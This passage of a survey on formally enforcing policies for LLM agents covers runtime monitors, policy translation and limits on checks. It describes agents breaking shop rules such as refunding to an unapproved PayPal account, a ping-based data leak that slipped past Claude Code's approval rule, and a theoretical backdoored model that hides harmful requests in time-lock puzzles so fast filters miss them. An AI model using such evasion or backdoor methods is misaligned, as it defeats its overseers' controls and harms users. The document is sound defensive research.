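In some cases the judge had overlooked facts that LEANGUARD used, as when it objected to 18 activations of phone roaming although the records showed that the customer's line was abroad. In others it had caught a real problem that no formal rule prohibited, such as an agent handing the customer to a human too early. A smaller group of objections came from the incorrectly recorded confirmations. The 6.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the guarded agents misbehaved, but a company could use such a judge to find runs that a person should review.

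### Checking a call as the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built the check into the process by which the model generates a call. Their system, Agent-C, keeps a record of earlier calls, their results and the relevant facts from the database. The model first writes the name of a tool and then its arguments. Once the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. A solver then looks for some way to continue that would satisfy every rule. If τ is the record so far, a the new call and Ψ the rules, Agent-C allows a only if

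(τ followed by a) ∧ Ψ is satisfiable

If the solver finds no such continuation, Agent-C erases the call back to the tool's name and has the model choose again. This requires the probabilities of the model's next tokens, which commercial providers don't fully reveal, so with their models Agent-C discards the call and asks for a new one. Both methods give the same guarantee, but with the small model Qwen3-8B, erasing and continuing used fewer tokens and led to 42.1% success on retail tasks, compared with 36.5% for asking again.

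In the refund example, the formal condition is close to the shop's own rule. A customer demands a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the policy in its instructions, tried to send the money to PayPal. Under Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human. The condition requires that the payment method match the one on the order or that its identifier contain "gift_card". As printed, it doesn't check that the gift card belongs to the customer, so the refund tool or another rule would have to check that.

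Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complied with the rules before a new call, it still complies afterwards. For a rule about the past, such as logging in first, this means the agent has followed the rule, but for a rule about the future, it means only that the agent could still follow it. For example, if an agent must close every file it opens, Agent-C can allow it to open one because a later call might close it. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C checks again and reports an error if the file is still open, but it can't force the agent to close it.

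The proof also assumes that no other process changes the database between the check and the action. In a shop, an employee might refund the same order by hand just after the check. LEANGUARD handles part of this problem by tying each approval to a version of the database.

Agent-C's design guarantees that agents follow the formal rules, and they did so in every run on retail and airline tasks. In 17 hostile retail scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful goal 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. The check slowed the runs. Ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds, compared with 333 without it.

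### Verifying a plan first

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, tried to avoid the problem of agents getting stuck after a denial. Their agent writes a plan before it calls any tools, as a diagram of steps with a condition on each branch. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that the plan follows the rules. For each tool call, it must prove that

(facts known at this step) ∧ (condition for taking this branch) ⇒ (what the tool requires)

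Dafny also checks that the plan can't get stuck between steps and that every route to completion obeys the policy. In one example, an airline allows a cancellation only if the passenger has not yet flown. The agent's plan looks up the reservation, confirms that the booking is less than 24 hours old and cancels. Dafny finds that the plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip, so the agent has to repair it, with up to eight retries. When the agent could build on a library of standard procedures that Soteria had already verified, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without the library.

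The model can still ignore its verified plan, so Soteria also has a monitor that checks each call. He and colleagues tested each part's contribution on 50 airline tasks. With unverified plans, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations and Gemini 3 Flash committed 27. With verified plans that used the library, they still committed 12 and 22, and adding the monitor reduced both counts to zero. The guarantee therefore comes from the monitor, while the plan mainly helps the agent finish by showing which permitted steps remain after a call is denied.

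The plan can also cover duties that a monitor can't enforce by blocking, such as reading a file back after writing it. If a tool's result contradicts its formal description, Soteria stops, because the proof relied on that description.

Soteria had no violations across four models and 207 tasks from three benchmarks. Its average success rate was 46.9%, 1.7 times the 27.5% of the best baselines, taking a simple average over the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. While auditing the results, He et al. corrected some formal rules and added missing ones, so the result of no violations is for rules revised on the same tasks.

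The factor of 1.7 is based on counting a task as a success only if the agent broke no rules. If every completed task counts, unguarded agents average 37.6%, and Soteria's 46.9% is 1.25 times as high. The stricter count is right for a shop that has to obey its rules, but it doesn't show that Soteria makes agents 70% better at their work.

### The price in completed tasks

| System and setting | Success without the check | Success with it | Does a success that broke a rule count? |
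|---|---|---|---|
| LEANGUARD with feedback, all τ²-bench tasks | 72.7% | 70.9% | Yes |
| LEANGUARD with feedback, retail only | 73.9% | 66.0% | Yes |
| LEANGUARD, read-only, DTap | 53.1% | 12.5% | Yes |
| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5% | 53.3% | No |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% | 80.5% | No |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 18.6% | Yes |

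Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers count tasks. Agent-C's figures exclude any task in which the agent broke a rule, so preventing violations can raise the score even if the agent completes no more tasks. LEANGUARD's figures include such tasks, which makes enforcement appear to reduce performance more.

Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 53.5% of retail tasks in He and colleagues' tests, where it ran at low reasoning effort, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B completed 86.0% of retail tasks from the same benchmark in Sankar and colleagues' tests. The setups were not identical, but a gap that large suggests Opus started from a weak baseline. Some of Soteria's gain may come from the extra reasoning that goes into planning, and a well-configured agent might gain much less.

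Soteria also costs more to run in conversations because the agent writes a new plan after each message. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80, compared with $0.32 without a guard. On Toolathlon, a set of long tasks in which the agent plans only once, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

The very low rate of safe completion that Sah reports is weak evidence about formal monitors. The verifier in those experiments was the same small language model as the agent, and after three attempts the system accepted the last proposal even if the verifier had rejected it. The setup used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as an unguarded agent and offered no guarantee.

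How much enforcement reduces task completion depends largely on what happens after a denial. Under LEANGUARD, agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 5.5% of cases after a bare refusal and 9.1% after a refusal with feedback. Agents solved the task in most runs where they recovered this way, compared with about 35% of runs where they were denied and never recovered.

Lean can sometimes find the correction. Sankar and colleagues took 252 denied calls whose only fault was a wrong argument, and used Lean to search for a small change to each that would provably satisfy the policy. It found one for 88 calls, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 of these, the change was to send a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran the search only afterwards, so no agent received the corrections. In a live shop, the agent would also have to ask the customer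 again, since someone who wanted $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard may not want to return the tablet if the money goes to a gift card instead.

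## Does the formal rule say what its authors meant?

A proof can show that a check enforces a formal rule, but somebody first has to turn an ordinary sentence into that rule. Language models now do much of this translation, and the best systems get roughly nine in ten policies right in tests. Automatic checks miss some of the errors. Some sentences also have no single correct translation, because their authors left some cases undecided.

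### One refund under eight rules

The shop's refund rule has two conditions, the original payment method and the customer's confirmation. A first translation into logic, for a proposed refund r, is

allow(r) ⇒ destination(r) = paid_with(order(r)) ∧ confirmed(r)

A programmer still has to define "paid_with" and "confirmed" in this rule, and the definitions matter. For example, suppose a customer buys two lamps for $200, paying $50 with a gift card and $150 with a credit card. She returns the cheaper lamp, which cost $80. Her bank has since closed the credit card and sent her a new one, with a different number, for the same account. The agent offers to refund $80 to the new card, and she answers, "Sure, whatever's quickest."

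| Question | Strict reading | Looser reading |
|---|---|---|
| Has she confirmed the details? | She must agree to this amount and this destination | She has seen the details and told the agent to go ahead |
| What is the original payment method? | The card number on the order | The bank account behind that card |
| Where does a partial refund go? | Back in the proportions she paid, so $20 to the gift card and $60 to the credit card | To any method she used, up to the amount it paid |

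All of these readings are defensible. "Whatever's quickest" might mean she would accept some other destination, so the strict reading of consent avoids a dispute. The shop's database probably holds only the card number, but the money came from the bank account. Splitting the refund stops customers from taking their money back first and leaving the gift card to pay for what they keep, though it makes refunds slower and harder to explain.

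Three questions with two possible answers each give eight formal rules. Every condition in a rule has to hold, and the strict answer to any one question blocks this refund, so seven of the eight rules block it and one allows it. All eight give the same result for a customer who paid with one card, still has that card and clearly accepted the refund to it, so a test set of ordinary refunds would not show which rule the shop had.

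### Settled and unsettled cases

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this problem in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but people who understand it can still disagree about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones.

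In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart gave two reasons why rule makers cannot avoid leaving some cases unsettled. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not fully decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. A shop that has never thought about split payments may therefore have no intention for the formal rule to match, in which case someone has to make a new decision about how to handle them.

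A proof cannot show whether a formal rule matches what its authors meant, because the proof starts from that rule. A developer could write a correct monitor for each of the eight refund rules, and Lean would accept all eight soundness proofs. People therefore still had to review LEANGUARD's policy by hand.

The shop could try to prevent disputes by writing more specific rules. Code can apply these, and staff can predict the results, but each rule covers only the cases its author thought of. A general principle, such as "money goes back to whoever paid", also covers store credit and replacement cards. But someone has to decide who paid when a man uses a joint account to buy his wife a lamp. If the shop leaves this to a model judge, the verdict may change with the wording of the policy. If a programmer defines "whoever paid" in code, the principle becomes another specific rule that leaves some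 cases unsettled.

### Cedar policies from a generator and critics

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a pipeline that drafts policies in Cedar, an Amazon Web Services language whose rules permit or forbid requests. A language model reads the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the written policy, and proposes a set of rules. A program then checks the rules for errors such as bad syntax, conflicts and rules that can never apply, and another model judges whether they match the source text. The first model revises the rules in response to both checks.

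Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar policies on recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with medical records. The written policy was synthetic and had 88 rules, 23 of which Hong and colleagues had earlier coded by hand. Among runs that already complied with those 23 rules, the Cedar policies blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 hostile ones. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their policies cover more of the written policy than the hand-coded rules do.

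In 86 of the ordinary runs, the agent tried to change a record, and the policies blocked 85 of them. This is weak evidence that the policies are faithful to the text, because a policy that forbade all changes would have blocked all 86. Without a false positive rate, we can't tell whether the policies have good coverage or block too much.

The translation determined much of what the rules allow. For example, the instruction to retrieve only what is needed became a ban on queries for more than 50 records, because legitimate queries in the recorded runs usually asked for ten or fewer. The rule therefore lets an agent fetch 50 irrelevant records but blocks a query for 60 blood-pressure readings that a doctor needs.

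Another instruction requires "explicit confirmation of the exact intended content" before any change. The formal version checks that the agent restated the patient's identity and that the user then confirmed. A doctor could confirm the patient's identity, and the agent could then enter the wrong dose without breaking the rule.

Two of the rules together also prevent an agent from filing a routine request unless it leaves the priority out. One rejects any service request with a stated priority other than "stat" (immediate), and the other rejects "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. A model copied the first rule from the earlier project's software to allow a fair comparison; the pipeline did not derive it from the policy text. The finished policy still enforces both rules. Mondl and colleagues argue that security engineers can read and audit Cedar policies, but they report no such review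 of this one.

### AutoCedar's reviewed bounds

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, move the review to before the policy exists. In their system, a language model breaks the text into small pieces and states each requirement as a short Cedar condition. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves each condition next to its source sentence. From the approved conditions, the system calculates a floor F, which is the set of requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling C, the set it may allow. A model then writes a policy that allows some set of requests P, and Cedar's analysis tool either proves that

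F ⊆ P ⊆ C

or returns a request for which this fails.

Vatsa and colleagues use a running example of a musician who shares an album online and lets band members download any track. One translation of this rule into Cedar gives each user a role, so anyone with the role "band member" can download the tracks, even if they play in a different band. Another checks whether the user belongs to the band that made the album. Both translations are valid Cedar, and the researchers point out that no later check can detect the wrong choice.

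One test of faithfulness compared AutoCedar's policies with independently compiled reference policies for 200 written requirements. A policy counted as correct only if it allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. AutoCedar succeeded in 178 cases (89%), while the same model writing policies directly succeeded in 132 (66%). A language model wrote the requirements from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than most real policies.

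Three of AutoCedar's 22 failures were runs that did not finish. In the other 19, the policy passed its proof but the bounds were wrong. In 17 of these, the floor included requests that the reference policy denied, so the proof guaranteed access that should have been denied. About one in ten proved policies was wrong.

AutoCedar did slightly worse on real requirements documents about course registration, conference reviewing and health records. Of 316 requests based on these documents, the vocabulary it generated could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. With direct generation, the vocabulary could express 253, and the policies decided only 109 of those correctly. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested AutoCedar with human reviewers, so it is unclear whether people would catch the mistakes in the bounds.

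### Specifications and verifiers in Lean

In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a specification in Lean for each policy rule, a program that checks the rule, and a proof that the program matches the specification. People then need to compare only the specification with the original sentence. A person did this for the 20 rules in the telecom policy of τ²-bench and found no mismatches. If those rules were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

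They also measured how well agents did with the generated checks. Qwen3-30B completed 32.2% of telecom tasks without checks and 83.8% with the full system, including the Lean verifiers. With Python verifiers that people had validated, it completed 87.7%. These results are indirect evidence that the checks are faithful to the rules, because a check can misrepresent a rule and still help an agent finish its task.

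The written policy was a bigger problem than its translation. With checks based only on the policy text, the agent completed 42.1% of tasks. Bhat and colleagues then studied the agent's behaviour on ten training tasks and added the rules they found missing, which raised the figure to 71.1%. For example, the policy let agents add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB, so even a perfect translation of the policy would have preserved the mistake.

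Even the wording of the refund rule varies within their paper. The first version allows money from a cancelled order to go only to the payment source. The second allows a refund to the original method or "a gift card", and the third allows one to the original method or "an existing gift card". A refund to a stranger's gift card breaks the first version and satisfies the second. Whether it satisfies the third depends on whether "existing" means that the card exists or that it is on the customer's account. The person who reviewed the telecom rules could not have caught this inconsistency, because the refund rule is a retail rule.

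### Agreement in every reachable state

Beyond these particular systems, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out what a faithful translation would have to achieve. A text N and a formal policy P should lead to the same decision in every state the deployed system can reach. For every such state s and every action a,

N permits a in s ⇔ P permits a in s

A program can compute the right-hand side, but someone has to interpret the text to get the left-hand side. If a language model does the interpreting, the answer is only probably right. For a split payment, there may be no right answer until the shop decides. So nobody can check the criterion directly, even for a system with few enough states to list.

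The paper proposes three ways to relax the criterion, all open research problems. One is to fix the vocabulary first, including what counts as sensitive data and which websites the agent may trust. Another is to restrict how people write policies, so that comparing text with logic becomes more reliable. The third is to accept some differences but bound them, and to keep the formal policy up to date as the task changes.

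*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) divides the problem into coverage (every relevant requirement in the text appears in the formal policy) and faithfulness (the text justifies every formal rule). A translation of the shop's policy would lack coverage if it left out the confirmation requirement, and would be unfaithful if it added a $500 limit nobody had asked for. The paper tests its own translations against a model's reading of the policy in recorded conversations. It acknowledges that this measures consistency with the model's interpretation, which could differ from what a person would have specified.

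### Facts that never reach the check

A rule can match its text perfectly and still give the wrong verdict because of the facts it receives. Let w be the real situation and f(w) the facts the system records about it. The check applies the rule P to those facts, computing P(f(w)). If two situations produce the same record but call for different verdicts, every P will be wrong about at least one of them.

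Consent given in conversation is often recorded without what the user consented to. One customer types "fine" after reading where the money will go, and another types "fine" about the time a courier will collect the parcel. If the system records "confirmed = true" for both, any rule that relies on this value will treat them the same. In the medical policy of Mondl and colleagues, software checks whether a doctor has reviewed a patient's allergies by searching the doctor's messages for a pattern of words such as "allergy", "checked" and "none", and passes only the result to the Cedar rule.

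Simple facts are easier to extract. In tests by Bhat and colleagues, a small model made no mistakes on 398 values from users' messages, such as account identifiers, phone numbers and countries. That is encouraging for a shop that needs an order number, but much less so for one that needs to know what a customer agreed to. If a value is missing, the researchers' verifier abstains and the agent carries on.

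Some formal languages can't express every part of a written rule. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) translate written access rules into a format that software from the US standards agency NIST can enforce. The format can't express conditions, so their translator keeps them as comments, which have no effect. Permission to register for a course before a deadline would become permission to register at any time. They also test a stricter version that leaves out conditional permissions, which would stop students from registering even before the deadline.

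A tool may also have an effect that is missing from the description a rule relies on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites. It did not ask before running "ping", a command for testing network connections. Ping can also send data out when it looks up a server's name, and the attack used this to leak secrets from a developer's machine without breaking the approval rule.

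### Translating the rule back

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) looks for translation errors by having a model formalise a rule, translate the result back into English and formalise that English again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they differ, a model tries to find and repair the step that went wrong.

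Among 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, those that failed this check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as those that passed, as measured by a separate language model. The check is therefore informative, but Amrollahi and colleagues stress that agreement does not prove a translation correct. If the first step turns "an existing gift card" into "any gift card", the English version and the second formal version will also refer to any gift card. The solver will then find the two formal versions equivalent because both contain the same error.

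Comparing the back-translation with the original sentence can catch this error. Habib and colleagues use a program to write each formal rule in English, then ask a language model whether the source sentence states it. Their translator made errors on 31 of 714 sentences. The check flagged 10.5% of the sentences, or about 75, for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. About one in three flagged sentences therefore had a real error. If the reviewer corrected all of these, five sentences would still be mistranslated.

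Checks of form alone do far worse. In earlier work by the same group, five tests of whether a policy was well formed caught only 9.2% of planted errors in meaning, such as a rule that opened a patient's whole record when the original sentence allowed only the medical identifier. A model that compares meanings also makes mistakes. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), people reviewed 74 Lean translations that compiled but failed an automatic test of meaning, and judged 16 of them faithful.

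*AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) has several language models formalise a privacy policy separately, then takes a majority vote. This should remove errors that only one model makes, but not a misreading that most models share. For the refund rule, the disagreements might be more useful than the winning version, because they could point to words the shop needs to define.

### Showing people cases

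Generated test cases let people choose between readings without having to read logic. Given two formal rules, a solver can search for a request that one allows and the other blocks. If one rule allows refunds to "any gift card" and the other only to "a gift card on the customer's account", the solver would find a request for a refund to a card that isn't on the account. A shop manager can say at once whether that refund should go through. Three such cases, one for each question about the lamp refund, would settle which of the eight rules the manager wants. But the solver can compare only the readings that someone has written down.

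People also need cases when they review formal rules directly. A reviewer who sees "role = band member" next to a sentence about band members could easily approve it. The mistake becomes obvious in a case where a member of some other band downloads the album. Reviewers may also disagree. In the data Habib and colleagues used, two annotators sometimes disagreed even on whether a sentence was, for example, a permission or an obligation.

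Some unsettled cases will still appear only after deployment. A shop can prepare for them by keeping several readings and using all of them at run time:

- allow the refund if every reading allows it;
- block it if every reading blocks it;
- otherwise, ask a person.

The lamp refund would go to a person. A shop could use AutoCedar's bounds the same way. The text leaves open requests that are inside the ceiling but outside the floor. AutoCedar lets the final policy allow or deny these requests, but the shop could send them to an employee instead.

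Like one of Hart's judges, the employee then has to decide a case that the rule leaves open. The shop should record each decision in the policy, or two employees may treat identical refunds differently. An employee is asked only if at least one reading differs from the others. If all the readings rely on the same mistaken record of consent, they may all allow a refund that the customer never agreed to, and no employee will be asked about it.

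## Which limits apply to every check?

Every check's guarantee holds only for the part of the world that someone has specified for the check, and researchers disagree about how much of the world people can specify well enough. No known impossibility theorem applies to every check. Some text filters must fail because they do far less computing than the model they protect, and a monitor that can only halt an agent can't make it finish a task. Neither limit prevents a monitor from comparing a refund with the payment record.

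### A theorem about input filters

Attackers have broken many filters in practice. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (July 2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved that in some cases every sufficiently fast filter must fail. In their proof, a filter reads a prompt and accepts or rejects it. Developers can query the protected model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights. It must accept nearly all innocent prompts, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything.

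The theorem starts from any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts and assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that take little time to make but a long time to solve. Under that assumption:

*There is a model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.*

The theorem proves that there is a model that defeats all fast filters, so switching to another fast filter won't help against that model. This is much weaker than proving that every model defeats them.

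The formal version takes any ordinary model M and constructs an altered model M′ that behaves identically to M on almost all the innocent prompts. Given a disguised harmful prompt, M′ responds almost exactly as M would to the undisguised version. A tester who tried only ordinary prompts would probably notice nothing unusual about M′.

### Why a fast filter runs out of time

The proof uses a puzzle that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. The solver has to find the remainder when a huge power is divided by n:

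r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Without the primes, the best known method is to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on t times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers at once doesn't help. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

For example, let r = 2, t = 10 and n = 7 × 11 = 77. A solver starts with 2, squares ten times modulo 77 and gets 16. The maker can instead divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, take the remainder, 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. This avoids little work here, but for a billion squarings and a realistic n, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications.

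In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in what looks like ordinary variation in a prompt's wording. The altered model has time to solve the puzzle and then acts on the request. A fast filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The proof requires innocent prompts to vary, because otherwise there would be nowhere to hide the puzzle.

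Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no shortcut, although cryptographers have relied on that assumption for decades. A large quantum computer could find the primes and break the puzzle. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof extends to newer time-lock puzzles that might resist quantum computers, so the formal result rests on a narrower assumption than the informal statement suggests.

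The formal theorem also requires the model to have far more computing power than the filter. It covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where t is the number of steps needed to solve the puzzle and ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5, a puzzle that takes a trillion steps to solve would defeat filters limited to well under a million steps. The theorem does not cover a filter that uses a tenth of the model's computing time, however large the model is.

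### What the filtering theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show that any model now in use is vulnerable. The altered model contains a routine for finding and solving hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network through a flaw that people had considered theoretical. This is a good reason to take strange flaws seriously, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a routine. Someone could add one deliberately, which should concern a shop that downloads its model from a source it doesn't trust.

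The main theorem doesn't cover a filter as capable as the model either. Ball and colleagues prove two other results for models that cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a public key. In those cases, no polynomial-time filter can detect the harmful prompts, even if it is more powerful than the model.

They also ask why anyone would keep an untrusted model if an equally capable trusted filter existed. One answer is that a shop may trust a judge to decide a narrow question, such as whether a customer agreed to a refund, but not to run the whole conversation.

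Access to the model's internals changes the problem too. The probe in Anthropic's final classifier system reads the protected model's activations, so it can use results that an outside filter would have to compute itself. The altered model has to unlock a request before acting on it, and a probe might detect the request then. The theorem doesn't establish whether this would work.

Most importantly for agents, the theorem doesn't apply to a monitor that checks only actions and not the prompt, such as the shop's code rule.

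Some filters rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it, like the sanitiser that cleaned tool results for an agent. Ball and colleagues show that these filters can also fail if a watermark in the text can survive the rewriting. That result is more conditional because, as they note, nobody yet has a watermark that is fully proven to resist editing.

### Filtering the output

An output filter has more information, since it reads both the prompt and the answer. For this case, Ball and colleagues separately prove that for every model, there is an altered model whose outputs are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's outputs. This holds even if the filter does more computing than the model.

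This proof depends mostly on its measure of harm, which represents what eventually happens in the world and is not available in advance to the model or the filter. In the construction, determining whether an output is harmful requires solving a puzzle that takes exponentially many steps.

The theorem therefore concerns harm that nobody could feasibly foresee from the text. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A refund to the wrong card is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is harder to recognise is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending excluding certain clients.

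They conclude that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They apply this to Bengio and colleagues' proposal to check other systems' actions with a "Scientist AI", which explains the world but pursues no goals. Even a guard stronger than the system it checks could miss some dangerous outputs. But the theorems establish this only for specially constructed models and harms. Experiments are still needed to measure how often a separate guard would fail on the models and harms that people actually face.

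### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem rules out a general method for analysing an agent's program and proving in advance that it will never misbehave.

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever issue a forbidden refund. If such a tool existed, we could use it to determine whether any program P ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs P in isolation and then issues a forbidden refund, and use the tool to check it. The new program would issue the refund exactly when P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a program finishes for every program.

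Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. He showed that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

A developer can still prove things about particular programs, or use a tool that sometimes returns "cannot tell". Soteria works this way when it rejects plans that its verifier can't prove safe, including some that are safe. Steve Omohundro, a proponent of provably safe systems, similarly argues in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that developers don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design their systems to be verifiable.

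A monitor avoids the problem by checking only whether the current call breaks a rule, given the facts and the history so far. This is easier than predicting everything the agent will ever do. Both the history and the list of rules are finite, so a well-designed check always returns an answer. That is how LEANGUARD can have a soundness theorem that covers every possible history.

The same difficulty arises when the proposed call is a script or other program. Predicting all of a script's effects before it runs is the kind of problem Rice's theorem covers. A monitor can deny scripts it can't analyse, as LEANGUARD does, or run them in a disposable copy of the system and inspect the effects, as Tether does. The monitor also needs a time limit for scripts that never finish.

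Rice's theorem doesn't apply to an agent with fixed limits on the length of its messages and the number of its steps, because such an agent has only finitely many possible runs. But there are far too many to check, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different messages of just 20 tokens. Robin Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

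### Monitors that can only halt

A monitor that checks a program one step at a time and terminates it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". Fred Schneider proved this in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000).

Let Γ be the set of runs that a rule permits. The rule is a safety property if, for every run σ outside Γ,

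there is a step i such that (the first i steps of σ) followed by τ is outside Γ, for every continuation τ

Shields enforce rules whose violations can't be undone later, such as "Never refund to a card that isn't on the order."

A monitor can't properly enforce the rule "Every customer who returns a tablet eventually gets a refund." Once the agent has recorded the return, the customer is owed money. Halting the agent at that point would prevent the refund, but if the monitor waits, the agent may never pay. The monitor can rule out every violation only by blocking all returns, including those the agent would have handled properly. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller who has taken payment. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

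Deadlines cause another problem. "Pay within five days" is a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and worked out which rules a monitor can still enforce.

A monitor also can't enforce exactly the rule that an agent reveals no secrets. A reply reveals a secret if the agent would have replied differently had the secret been different, and this can't be determined from a single run. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of sending no messages after reading a file, but this also blocks harmless messages.

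Schneider's result helps explain why blocking forbidden actions so often leaves tasks unfinished. The rule "the agent helps the customer" requires something to happen eventually, and halting the agent cannot make it happen. Dantas and colleagues found no approach in their 38 studies that was at once sound, complete, scalable, grounded in the meaning of the rules and able to preserve the agent's usefulness. They did not prove that such an approach is impossible, so a better system could still have all five properties.

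### Monitors that can edit

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a more powerful monitor, which can suppress an action or insert one of its own. It can therefore accept a series of actions from a program but hold them back, then release them together once the series is complete.

Suppose an exchange requires the agent to cancel the old item, record the price difference and reserve the new item. Stopping halfway would leave the order inconsistent. An editing monitor, like a database transaction, can hold all three changes until the last one arrives, so the database stays unchanged if the agent stops early.

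Ligatti and colleagues proved that such monitors can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal property". Such a property permits an endless run exactly when it permits infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings, so the program has to keep returning to an acceptable state. The property is reasonable if a computer can decide whether it permits any given finite run, and if it permits doing nothing.

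All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some rules about what must eventually happen, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor can enforce this rule by holding back every action until the program performs the audit. It doesn't have to force the audit, because none of the program's actions take effect without one.

Overlapping duties are harder to enforce. Ligatti and colleagues consider a rule that every resource a program opens must eventually be closed. If the program always opens another before closing the last, there may never be a moment when everything is closed and the monitor can safely release the actions it is holding. A busy shop that requires every return to be settled has the same problem, since new returns arrive before old ones are finished. Treating each order as a separate transaction would avoid much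 of this.

An editing monitor also can't hold back an action whose real result the agent needs. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide that the email shouldn't be sent. So the shop can hold back changes to its own database, but it can't take back a request for a customer to confirm a refund. A monitor can't insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have, either.

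### The case for guarantees about the world

A monitor can guarantee that the agent sent a refund to the recorded card, but not that the customer will get her money. If the card's account is closed, that depends on what her bank does with the payment.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees to cover such consequences. Their proposal has three parts:

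- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing how far the system meets the specification according to the world model.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. A system can combine different kinds, for example by modelling its sensors precisely and people loosely.

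The model is deliberately loose. It can list everything a customer might do rather than predict what she will do, and the verifier must show that the specification holds in each case. Shields in reinforcement learning use a similar model of their environment.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps gives a real-world probability of safety of at least

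(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.01%, the bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps but only 37% after 10,000. A long task therefore needs a much better model than a short one.

The best argument for using a world model is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. Testing, for example, assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. With a world model, people can at least examine the assumptions.

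They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would need to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second argument is weaker because a guarantee has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. A neural network may also predict well without containing a model that anyone can inspect or use in a proof.

### Why critics doubt the world model

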